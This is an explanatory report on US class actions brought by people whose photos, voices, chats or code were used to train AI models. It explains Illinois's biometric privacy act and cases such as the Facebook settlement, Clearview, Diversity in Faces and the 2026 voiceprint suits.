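# Class actions by people whose data trained AI models

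## How can people sue together over data used to train AI?

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In the United States, people have brought class actions against companies that used their photographs, voices, messages, computer code or chatbot conversations to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The plaintiffs rely mostly on privacy law, especially rules about biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as the geometry of a face. The defendants include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as much smaller firms such as Clearview AI, which sells a search engine for faces to government agencies.

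Companies want the data to train models, the mathematical systems at the core of AI products. Developers train a model by running a program over a huge number of examples. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's results fit the examples well, so developers don't have to write out rules for recognising a face or answering a question. A person whose picture or message is among the examples has contributed to the product, usually without knowing it.

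The litigation raises two questions. The first is whether the suits change how developers collect data and train models. The second is whether judges recognize ingestion harm, which is injury from collecting data or training on it regardless of what the model later produces, or only output harm, which is injury from what the trained model produces, such as a private address in a chatbot's answer.

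### The path of a photograph

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a wedding guest on a business website. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces how such pictures reach DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images made for training AI models.

First, Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, saves the page by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. The site's owner can claim that a scraper broke the terms of use or interfered with the site's servers. Reddit, suing alone, has made such claims against the AI developer Anthropic, according to *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026), a survey of AI cases by the law firm ZwillGen. At this stage, the guest can claim invasion of privacy, and the photographer can claim copyright infringement.

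The dataset's makers then take the picture's web address and caption from the archive, download the picture, filter out sexual material, mark the faces and remove duplicates. The CommonPool team published only a table of addresses and captions, so everyone who wants the dataset has to scrape the pictures again. The guest has a further complaint if a company measures their face and stores the resulting faceprint, a numerical description that may identify a person. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires consent to collect a faceprint.

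Once a developer trains on the picture, the guest can claim unjust enrichment, arguing that the developer profited at the guest's expense and should hand over the gain. If the trained model generates an image almost identical to the original, as researchers have shown the image generators Stable Diffusion and Imagen can do, the photographer has a visible copy to sue over. If a company uses the guest's likeness commercially, the guest can invoke the right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice.

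As personal data passes from websites to datasets to AI developers, it becomes harder to say who is responsible for it. The CommonPool team set its software to blur faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool missed at least 100 million images of real faces, and any user can turn the blurring off. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. AI developers often do not disclose what data they trained on. A wedding guest whose photo ended up in such a dataset may therefore have a plausible grievance but no way to prove that a particular company used the photo.

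### The path of a chat message

The company that receives a chatbot message is often also the one that trains on it. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Most let users opt out, but the rest did not.

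A chatbot user who describes a medical symptom may have different legal claims depending on what happens to the message. If an outside company captures it in transit, the user can bring a wiretap claim. If the chatbot's owner keeps it longer than promised, or shows it to people the user did not expect, the claim is for breach of contract or deception. Two ChatGPT users made this kind of accusation in September 2026, alleging that reviewers at outside companies read conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Training on the message may support claims of unjust enrichment or unfair business practice. If the model later repeats the symptom alongside the user's name, the injury is an output harm, which is much easier to explain to a judge.

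### Who sues

Some plaintiffs never dealt with the developer, which scraped material that they or others had made public. They include the people in Clearview's database and the programmers who sued over Copilot, a coding assistant from GitHub and its owner Microsoft. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* describes another such suit, in which seven plaintiffs, including broadcast journalists, allege that Google extracted voiceprints, the vocal equivalent of faceprints, from thousands of hours of recorded speech. Because these plaintiffs signed nothing, the developer can't point to a consent form. It can argue that the material was public, which is a strong defense under some laws. California's main privacy statute, for example, excludes most publicly available information.

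Users of a service have a contract with the company, which gives them promises to enforce. But the same contract may contain their consent to training, or an arbitration clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator and usually bans class actions.

People can be recorded by AI tools that someone else chose to use. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who telephoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that a voice agent from another company, SoundHound AI, answered, transcribed the call and kept what she said to improve its models. A second suit concerns Granola, a notetaking program that allegedly records meetings through the user's own microphone and speakers, so other participants don't see a bot in the meeting. Granola's customers can opt out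 of training, but the other participants have no account through which to do so.

One case can include more than one group. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that a suit over Meta's camera glasses now covers bystanders as well as owners. The plaintiffs allege that Meta stores private videos to train its models. Bystanders perhaps have the clearest argument on consent, since they never agreed to anything.

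### Why they sue as a group, and who pays

Class actions let people sue together over losses too small to pursue alone. *Class Action Lawsuits* (Lewis and Freeman, 2018), a primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a company that costs a million consumers $30 each. Hardly anyone would sue alone, since, as the former judge Richard Posner put it, "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". A single suit on behalf of all of them would be worth $30 million. Individual losses are even harder to price with training data, because a licence for one photograph among 12.8 billion would sell for next to nothing. Plaintiffs are therefore drawn to laws that provide statutory damages, a sum the defendant owes for each violation without proof of financial loss.

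Lawyers take these cases on contingency, which means they cover the costs and collect a fee only if the class recovers something. The judge must find the fee reasonable. This arrangement makes small claims possible, but a lawyer may be tempted by a settlement that pays a good fee and gives the class little. Lawyers typically choose the named plaintiffs, and a class member with $30 at stake has little reason to supervise the lawyers. A very large class can also make a trial so risky that a company settles a weak claim.

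Many scholars see the class lawyer as a "private attorney general", a private person who does part of the state's policing. Class lawyers can enforce a law this way only if lawmakers include a private right of action, which Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection, new data privacy law must include*, defines as the ability of regular people to sue businesses over an alleged violation.

Government agencies can also enforce privacy law alongside private lawsuits, and their actions can be powerful. In a May complaint against Meta, the law firm Loevy (2026) cites the company's $1.4 billion settlement with the State of Texas over biometric data, far more than the $68.5 million that resolved a private BIPA case about Instagram. But officials have used their powers unevenly. King and colleagues (2025) report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had by then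 made three companies delete data and algorithms built on personal information, but had not acted against any large chatbot developer for privacy violations.

### From complaint to settlement

A case begins with a complaint, which sets out the allegations and describes the class. At this stage it is a proposed class action and binds only the named parties. If several law firms file overlapping suits, a panel of federal judges can send them to one court, as it did with eleven cases against Clearview.

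The defendant usually answers with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiffs would have no case even if their allegations were true. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta asked judges in August 2026 to throw out suits by narrators and others over voice data. Judges often dismiss some claims and let others go forward. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that in May 2023 the judge in the Copilot case dismissed claims including unjust enrichment, negligence and breach of GitHub's privacy policy, but allowed others, such as breach of open-source licences.

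Plaintiffs in federal court must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Bleicher and Landis suspect that the Chipotle caller avoided federal claims to stay in state court, where standing rules can be looser.

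Claims that survive go to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. People who suspect their data went into a model may then get their first real look at the training set.

Next comes certification, the judge's decision on whether the case may proceed for the whole class. Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets four basic conditions:

- The class is too large for everyone to join individually. More than 40 members generally suffice.
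- The members share questions of law or fact.
- The claims of the class representatives, the named plaintiffs who act for the absent members, are typical of the class.
- The representatives and their lawyers will protect the absent members' interests.

In most suits for money, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and members receive notice and a chance to opt out. Data cases look well suited to this, since one automated process treated everybody alike. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025) describes a biometric case, unrelated to training, in which an appeals court upheld a class of more than 100,000 people who had tried on products virtually through Amazon. Differences in state law weigh against a class action, because a class spread over fifty states may have no single legal question to try.

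A case often ends if the judge refuses to certify the class, while certification often leads the defendant to negotiate a settlement. Few class actions reach trial. A settlement binds every class member who has not opted out, and it can end claims that nobody raised in the lawsuit, so Rule 23 requires the judge to hold a hearing and find that the deal is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers how well the class was represented, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the risks of trial and the lawyers' fees, and whether the deal treats members equitably relative to each other.

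A settlement can fail on the last point. On 13 July 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago vacated the approval of the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, in an opinion by Judge Hamilton (2026). Residents of four states would have received five or ten times as much as other class members, and no representative had represented only those other members. The case went back to the trial court more than six years after the press exposé that prompted it.

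### Which laws they use

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, recounts the failure of bills in 2022 and 2024 and the poor prospects of a third, the SECURE Data Act. A recurring obstacle is disagreement over whether a federal law should override stronger state ones. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, an industry association's announcement, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws. But a class cannot sue under a statute that only officials can enforce, and California's law, the broadest of them, does not prohibit collecting personal data. Plaintiffs therefore rely on older laws, several at a time. The table covers the main ones, and its examples are allegations except where it notes a ruling.

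| Legal claim | What plaintiffs say the company did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretapping | Intercepted or recorded a communication without the required consent: generally one party's under federal law, every party's for confidential conversations in California | Granola |
| Biometric privacy (BIPA) | Collected a faceprint or voiceprint without notice and written consent | Clearview |
| Computer access | Entered a computer without authorisation | Otter.ai, a meeting notetaker |
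| Invasion of privacy | Intruded where a reasonable person would expect privacy | SoundHound |
| Right of publicity | Exploited a person's name, face or voice commercially | Voice actors against Lovo, a voice-cloning firm; a judge let the claim proceed |
| Breach of contract | Broke its own terms, its privacy policy or a licence | Copilot; a judge let the licence claim proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Kept a gain made at the plaintiffs' expense | Clearview |
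| Unfair competition | Misled people or treated them unfairly | Otter.ai |
| Copyright | Copied a protected work, or removed the author's name and licence terms | Copilot; a judge dismissed the claim over removed names and licence terms, and that ruling went to appeal |

Some of these claims are easier to defeat early than others. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), an analysis of the Otter.ai case, points out that privacy statutes have technical elements, such as whether the words were intercepted in transit, and a defendant who wins on one of them can end the claim early. Unfair competition and invasion of privacy claims depend on what a reasonable person would expect, which judges are less ready to decide at the outset.

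How closely a law fits the conduct at issue also matters. In the Clearview appeal, Hamilton agreed with the trial judge that the California, New York and Virginia claims were "novel and untested" compared with the Illinois claims, because none of those three states' laws specifically targeted the use of biometric data.

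## Why do so many of these cases rest on an Illinois biometric law?

When the Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), companies were testing finger scanners at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias in the state. Legislators worried that a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint. They wrote the law broadly enough to cover almost any private company that measures a face or a voice, and they let individuals sue to enforce it. According to the online legal guide *Illinois Biometric Privacy Laws* (Recording Law, 2026), no other state's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue companies.

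### What a company must do

The act places five duties on private companies:

- A company that holds biometric data must publish a written policy for keeping and destroying it. The data must go once it has served its original purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.
- Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long, and must obtain a written release. An electronic signature is enough, and an employer may make the release a condition of the job.
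- The company may not sell, lease, trade or "otherwise profit from" the data.
- It may not disclose the data without consent, unless the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
- It must guard the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it guards other sensitive information, such as account numbers.

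A company can comply with the consent rule fairly easily for its own users or staff, but one that scrapes photographs of strangers would need a signature from each of them before measuring their faces, which is close to impossible. The ban on profiting has no exceptions, even for people who consent.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. A plaintiff who wins may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are larger. The court can also award legal fees and costs, and it can issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or to stop doing it.

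### Photographs and face geometry

The act defines biometric identifiers as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes photographs, along with signatures, tattoo descriptions, eye colour and other items. The act also protects "biometric information", meaning data based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not data derived from the excluded items.

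In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Chicago rejected Google's argument that because the act excludes photographs, it also excludes face scans made from them. The judge defined a biometric identifier as a "biology-based set of measurements" that can be used to identify a person. A photograph is not a set of measurements, but software that maps the face in it can produce one. A company can therefore store photographs of Illinois residents legally under the act but can violate it by running face-recognition software on them.

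Companies have also argued that they never used their measurements to identify anyone. Apple argued this in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a case over face scans in its Photos app. The judge ruled that the law covers data that could identify a person, whatever the company does with it, although a later order vacated the judgment on other grounds. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed a class action over the app to advance, according to Bilyk's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Samsung defeated a suit by phone and tablet users. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that the appeals court found they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data.

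Some organisations are exempt altogether. The act does not apply "in any manner" to financial institutions that fall under the privacy rules of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, or to their affiliates. A customer whose bank records a voiceprint without asking has no claim under BIPA. State and local agencies are exempt too, and so are their contractors while working for them. Courts do not always accept a claim to an exemption:

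- Union Pacific, a railway company, could not use the contractor exemption to stop a suit by truck drivers over fingerprint scans, according to Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*.
- An eyewear company with a virtual try-on tool relied on the act's exclusion of health-care data. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that the appeals court wanted more evidence before deciding whether the exclusion applied.

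### A violation is injury enough

People can sue under the act without having lost anything. This was unsettled for the act's first decade, until the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019). Stacy Rosenbach had sued an amusement park for taking her son's thumbprint without the required notice and consent, but she did not allege that anyone had misused it. The court ruled unanimously that she didn't need to, because a company that breaks the act's rules violates a person's legal right, and that violation is enough of an injury to sue over.

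This ruling made BIPA well suited to disputes over training data, where hardly anyone can show they lost money. It also makes classes easier to certify, because a court need not examine what happened to each person after the violation. Plaintiffs also have plenty of time to sue, since the Illinois Supreme Court set a five-year deadline for all BIPA claims (ArentFox Schiff, *Illinois Supreme Court Holds That Every Unlawful Biometric Scan or Transmission*, 2023).

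### One scan or every scan?

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant where employees scanned a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and computers. She alleged that the company did not ask for consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. White Castle replied that she had sued too late, since any violation had occurred with the first scan in 2008. Cothron argued that each scan was a new violation. Because the act awards damages for "each violation", her reading could make White Castle liable for billions of dollars.

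The Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Cothron in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). The majority reasoned that the system had to capture an employee's fingerprint every time to compare it with the stored copy. It applied the same reasoning to transmissions, so a new claim arose each time White Castle sent the print to an outside vendor without consent. The dissenters replied that later scans took no further privacy from the employee because White Castle already had the print after the first one, just as telling someone your middle name again discloses nothing new.

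The dissent seems right about the loss of privacy, but the majority had a practical point. A company that has already broken the law has little reason to start complying if further violations cost it nothing.

White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The majority answered that judges can award less because, under the act's wording, a plaintiff "may" recover damages. It also invited legislators to reconsider the policy. When the court refused a rehearing, the dissenters warned again that the ruling "threatens the survival of businesses in Illinois", according to the National Law Review.

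Legislators changed the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which the person can recover once. The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. A person may still have two claims if their employer took both a fingerprint and a face scan, or collected a fingerprint and then passed it to a vendor, so the summary lawyers often give, one recovery per person, is a little too simple.

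The amendment did not make clear whether it covered cases already under way, and trial judges disagreed. The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) reported that a federal judge in Chicago had applied it to older violations that November. But according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, at least three federal trial courts and several state courts ruled that it did not apply to them.

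On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the amendment applies to pending cases. Illinois courts generally apply a new law to pending cases if it changes only the remedy, not people's underlying rights (Canter, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). The judges concluded that the amendment changed only the remedy, because companies had the same duties as before and plaintiffs could just collect less. One plaintiff who alleged 1,500 scans had been able to seek up to $7.5 million, but is now limited to one recovery of at most $5,000.

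The *Clay* ruling does not bind Illinois state courts, which have final authority over Illinois law. When Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared, the state's appellate courts had not ruled on the question. Experts still expect *Clay* to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

*Clay* may also move some cases out of federal court. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026) notes that judges may have to reconsider whether they have jurisdiction. Most large class actions reach federal court under a statute that requires more than $5 million in dispute. If each member can recover $5,000 only once, a class needs more than 1,000 members to qualify. Smaller cases could go to state judges, who are free to disagree with *Clay*.

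### The Facebook settlement

The best-known BIPA case was about facial recognition rather than model training. It concerned Tag Suggestions, a feature Facebook launched in 2010 that looked for faces in photographs users uploaded and suggested which friends to name. To recognise those friends, Facebook stored a faceprint of each one, called a "face template", and compared it with new pictures. Three users sued in 2015, alleging that Facebook had collected their face scans without notice or consent and had no proper retention policy.

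The judge certified a class of Illinois users for whom Facebook had created and stored a template after 7 June 2011. Facebook appealed and lost in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case. The two sides agreed to settle for $550 million shortly before the judge was due to set a trial date.

Judge James Donato rejected the deal, concerned that it discounted the act's damages too heavily, required little real change from Facebook, and released too many claims. Facebook then added $100 million and agreed to turn face recognition off by default for users who had not opted in. It also agreed to delete class members' templates unless they gave new consent. Donato approved the $650 million settlement in February 2021 in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021).

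Facebook estimated that the class had 6.9 million members, but the list of people who might belong, and so should receive notice, had 9.4 million. By December 2020, 1,571,608 people had filed claims, about 22% of the estimated class, compared with the 4% to 9% typical in consumer class actions. Facebook had notified people in their news feeds as well as by email. On a behavioural economist's advice, anyone who tried to leave the claims website without filing had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to others.

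Donato expected each claimant to receive at least $345. The lawyers asked for $110 million in fees, which Donato calculated at $3,654 an hour, and received $97.5 million. The three class representatives got $5,000 each. Only 109 people opted out of the settlement. More than five million class members filed no claim and got no money, but they still gave up their right to sue Facebook over its face recognition because they hadn't opted out.

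The settlement was large, but far less than the damages Facebook might have owed. The table shows those damages for a class of 6.9 million, counting only the failure to obtain consent. The scan counts are illustrative because the order does not include the number of times Facebook scanned each face.

| Violations per person | At $1,000 (negligent) | At $5,000 (intentional or reckless) |
|---|---|---|
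| 1, as under the 2024 amendment | $6.9 billion | $34.5 billion |
| 10 scans, as under *Cothron* | $69 billion | $345 billion |
| 100 scans, as under *Cothron* | $690 billion | $3.45 trillion |

The $650 million came to about $94 per class member, less than a tenth of the lowest figure in the table. Objectors said this was too little. They estimated the chance of winning at trial at 15% or more, which they said made the case worth about $1.88 billion.

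Donato dismissed the 15% as a number "pulled out of thin air". The class could have lost everything if a jury had found that the act didn't reach Facebook's servers outside Illinois, that Facebook had used photographs rather than scans of face geometry, or that users had consented. It could also have lost if the jury had found that Facebook honestly believed it was following the law, and so hadn't even been negligent. Even if the class had won, an award of many billions might have violated Facebook's constitutional right to due process by punishing it far out of proportion to the harm.

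Donato's caution was reasonable under the law at the time. The settlement came two years before *Cothron*, so neither side knew that the state's highest court would count every scan as a separate violation. Other technology companies settled BIPA suits for much less: Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

### Strangers in the photographs

The Facebook class included only users. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software had analysed his face. Donato ruled against Zellmer on the consent claim, reasoning that Facebook could not possibly get permission from every stranger who appeared in a picture.

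The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). The act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so a company can owe duties to people it has never dealt with. This helps anyone whose pictures a company has scraped.

Zellmer lost anyway, because of how Tag Suggestions worked. The software found a face in the picture, cropped and straightened the image, and turned it into a "face signature", a string of numbers. It compared the signature with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had face recognition switched on, then deleted it immediately, whether or not it matched. Facebook made templates only for users, so it had none for Zellmer.

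A Facebook product manager said that no one could reconstruct a face from the numbers and that Facebook could not use them to identify non-users. Zellmer pointed out that the software could predict a person's age and gender from a signature. The judges replied that knowing someone's gender only halves the number of people it could be, and noted that the software had once matched Zellmer to a woman. They concluded that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and that on this evidence a face signature could not.

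The decision does not rule out similar claims by other plaintiffs. It rests on evidence that Zellmer failed to rebut, and someone with better technical experts might rebut it. The judges also did not decide whether making a signature and deleting it within a fraction of a second amounts to collecting it. Goldman (2024), a law professor, points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that the Ninth Circuit is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute. Goldman expects BIPA litigation to "slow down a lot" if other courts follow the ruling. If they don't, a higher court may have to resolve the conflict.

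The result is also odd because it means the same kind of measurement may be biometric data for one person and not for another, depending on what else the company has on file. Facebook used face signatures to recognise its users, but could not identify Zellmer from his, largely because it had no template of him for comparison.

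## What has happened to suits over faces and voices used in training?

No court has yet ruled, in a suit over training data, on whether training itself can violate the Illinois act. The first suits, over a dataset of faces, ended in private agreements or in rulings that too little had happened in Illinois. A second group, over speech models, began in May 2026.

### The Diversity in Faces cases

In the 2010s, face-recognition systems worked well on light-skinned men and less well on everyone else. To help, researchers at IBM built Diversity in Faces, a dataset that other developers could use to estimate how varied their own collections were. Judge Robart (2022) recounts in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* that the researchers took one million pictures from about 100 million that Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, had released in 2014. They measured the faces in ten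 ways, such as distances and ratios between features, symmetry, skin colour, and predicted age and gender. IBM gave the dataset for free to researchers who agreed not to use it commercially or to identify anyone in it.

Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, who live in Illinois, had been posting photographs to Flickr since 2008. Unlike most people who suspect a company used their data, they could prove it, because the dataset included at least 61 of Vance's pictures and 24 of Janecyk's. In 2020, Illinois residents whose pictures were in the dataset filed suits against IBM and four companies that had allegedly used it.

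| Defendant | What it did with the dataset | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Built it and shared it | Dismissed by agreement |
| FaceFirst | Allegedly used it | Dismissed by agreement |
| Microsoft | A contractor and an intern downloaded it and found it unsuitable | Summary judgment for Microsoft, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Downloaded it for evaluation and decided against using it | Summary judgment for Amazon, the same day |
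| Google | Allegedly used it | Dismissed in 2024 |

A judge grants summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* counts Google's win as a summary judgment too. But Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* describes a dismissal based on the complaint alone, which was very rare for this kind of defence. Inside Privacy also implies that IBM and FaceFirst settled. The IBM case was probably the most important of the five, because IBM had measured the faces.

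Microsoft trained nothing on the dataset, although people often describe these as cases about training. Its contractor was comparing face-recognition products, including one Microsoft was thinking of buying. He ran Microsoft's software on some of the pictures but gave up on them because they were poor quality and looked nothing like passport photographs. The intern was studying how people judge the similarity of faces and needed several pictures of each person. She looked through the dataset for about half an hour and didn't find them. Amazon likewise told the court that it had never used the dataset to develop or improve a product, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft, Amazon granted summary judgement in biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

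### Why Illinois law did not reach Microsoft

An Illinois statute applies only within the state unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, and in BIPA it did not. Plaintiffs therefore have to show that the events behind their claim happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Judge Robart let the case against Microsoft go forward in March 2021 based on the allegations, but at summary judgment he required evidence.

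Vance and Janecyk argued that they lived in Illinois, had taken and uploaded the pictures there, and had been injured there. They also said Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the dataset in a Chicago data centre. Robart held that this was not enough. The people who downloaded the dataset had been in Washington and New York, and the part of the act at issue covers obtaining biometric data, not storing it in encrypted form afterwards. He distinguished the Facebook case because Facebook had offered a service to people in Illinois and scanned their pictures itself. Here, Flickr, Yahoo and IBM had collected the pictures and measured the faces in them before Microsoft was involved.

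This reasoning helps companies that train on data someone else has prepared. A dataset may pass through several organisations, and the one that profits from it may not be the one that measured the faces. Even IBM, which made the measurements, could raise a territorial defence because its researchers and servers were all in New York. An Illinois resident whose faceprint was taken from a picture posted in Chicago could therefore find that the Illinois act applies to none of the companies involved.

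Still, the facts were unusually favourable to Microsoft. The ruling is less helpful to a company that itself measures the faces or voices of Illinois residents and sells the resulting product in the state.

Robart also rejected the unjust enrichment claim, because no evidence showed that Microsoft had made money from the plaintiffs' biometric data. So a person who proves that a company downloaded their photograph may still lose if the company did nothing valuable with it.

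### The 2026 suits

In May 2026, the seven plaintiffs who accuse Google of extracting voiceprints from recorded speech filed similar proposed class actions against Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Adobe, Samsung and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a Chicago broadcaster with three Peabody awards, and Lindsey Dorcus, a narrator of more than 200 audiobooks. Independent musicians had already brought similar suits against Google and two makers of AI music generators, Suno and Uncharted Labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026). A proposed class action over photographs on Facebook and Instagram followed in September, and Meta has asked the court to dismiss it.

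The voice plaintiffs have an advantage over Vance and Janecyk because they accuse each company of doing the extraction itself. Their lawyers also seem to have anticipated the territorial problem. In the suit against Meta, Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) defines the class by recordings made in Illinois. It also lists Meta's Chicago office, its sales of smart glasses in the state, and the Illinois users of its voice products. The plaintiffs argue that the models contain their voiceprints, so Meta spreads those voiceprints whenever it supplies the models to someone in Illinois.

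The plaintiffs also point to a tool that dubs videos on Instagram and Facebook into other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. Meta allegedly withheld it only from Illinois and Texas, whose biometric laws had already cost the company a great deal of money. The plaintiffs call this an admission that the laws apply. It is weaker evidence than that, because a company might withhold a product simply to avoid being sued again. The tool also copies the voice of the person using it, which is different from training on a stranger's recordings.

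In September 2024 Meta signed contracts to use the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena and other celebrities, reportedly for millions of dollars each. The plaintiffs infer that Meta knew how to ask permission and chose not to ask them because finding and contacting millions of speakers would have slowed it down. If a jury agreed that Meta's choice was intentional or reckless, the act's higher rate of $5,000 per violation would apply. The plaintiffs claim that Meta broke five duties to each person, so damages could reach $25,000 per class member even under the 2024 amendment.

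### From a recording to a voiceprint

Nobody accuses Meta of keeping a file labelled with Marin's name and the measurements of her voice. The plaintiffs have to argue that training a speech model produces voiceprints as a matter of course. Their account, which centres on a Meta speech generator called Voicebox, runs as follows:

1. Meta gathers recordings. The plaintiffs estimate hundreds of thousands of hours across its speech models, some of it scraped from public websites. Meta has disclosed that Voicebox learned from more than 50,000 hours of English speech, but not who was speaking.
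2. Software compresses each recording into a sequence of tokens, which are numerical codes for short stretches of sound. The plaintiffs say that these codes preserve what is distinctive about the speaker.
3. The training program hides parts of the sequence, and the model learns to fill them in. A good guess has to match the voice on either side of the gap, so the model must pick up features such as pitch, timbre and accent.
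4. What the model learns stays in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
5. Given two seconds of someone's speech, the finished model can read out new text in that person's voice.

The plaintiffs argue that a model could not copy a voice from such a short sample unless it had learned to represent what makes speakers different. They say those representations are voiceprints, whatever researchers call them.

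The argument doesn't prove as much as the plaintiffs need. A good impressionist who has listened to thousands of people can imitate a new voice after hearing a few words, without necessarily remembering each of those people. Similarly, Voicebox's ability to copy a stranger shows that it has learned how voices vary in general. The two-second sample supplies the particular voice. The model might copy strangers just as well if Marin's recordings had never been in the training data.

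The plaintiffs may do better with the numbers the system computes while it processes a recording than with the model's parameters, which last but may not identify anyone. Those numbers come from one person's voice and might be distinctive enough to identify that person. But they may exist only briefly, like the face signatures in Zellmer, and it is still unsettled whether creating them so briefly counts as collecting them.

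### What Google and Meta say in reply

Both companies moved to dismiss in late July 2026, and the motions were still pending in August. Google told the court that it trains on licensed YouTube content, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), a news digest. The fullest account of the arguments comes from the privacy-compliance company Kaamel, in *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* Google makes three points:

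- The plaintiffs have not identified which of their recordings Google used. That a recording is online shows only that Google could have used it.
- A product that produces natural-sounding speech need not contain anyone's voiceprint.
- The plaintiffs do not allege that anyone would recognise one of them in Google's AI voices.

Meta concentrates on the first point and calls the claims speculation.

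The first point is awkward for the plaintiffs, who plead mostly on "information and belief", meaning that they believe their claims but lack direct knowledge. They reply that Meta has never published a full list of its sources. If judges required specifics at this stage, plaintiffs would need facts that only the companies have, but without that requirement anyone with a recording online could sue any company with a speech model. The plaintiffs' professions help them somewhat, because a company that wants clear, expressive English speech has good reason to use audiobooks and radio. Meta says it also trained Voicebox on about 50,000 hours of multilingual audiobooks.

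Google's third point seems less persuasive under BIPA, which regulates collection whether or not the company reproduces anyone's voice. A recognisable voice does help plaintiffs under other laws. David Greene, a former host at the US public radio network NPR, sued Google on his own over an AI voice in its NotebookLM research tool. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge ruled in October 2026 that Google must answer Greene's claims.

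### Can the numbers identify anyone?

The most useful guidance so far comes from cases about voice features. In 2022 a judge considered *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, in which a customer alleged that an automated drive-through measured people's voices to recognise repeat visitors. Kaamel explains that the judge thought pitch, accent or volume alone could not identify a person, but let the case continue because the customer had alleged that the system combined such measurements to pick out individuals. On this reasoning, software that only works out what someone said does not necessarily create a voiceprint.

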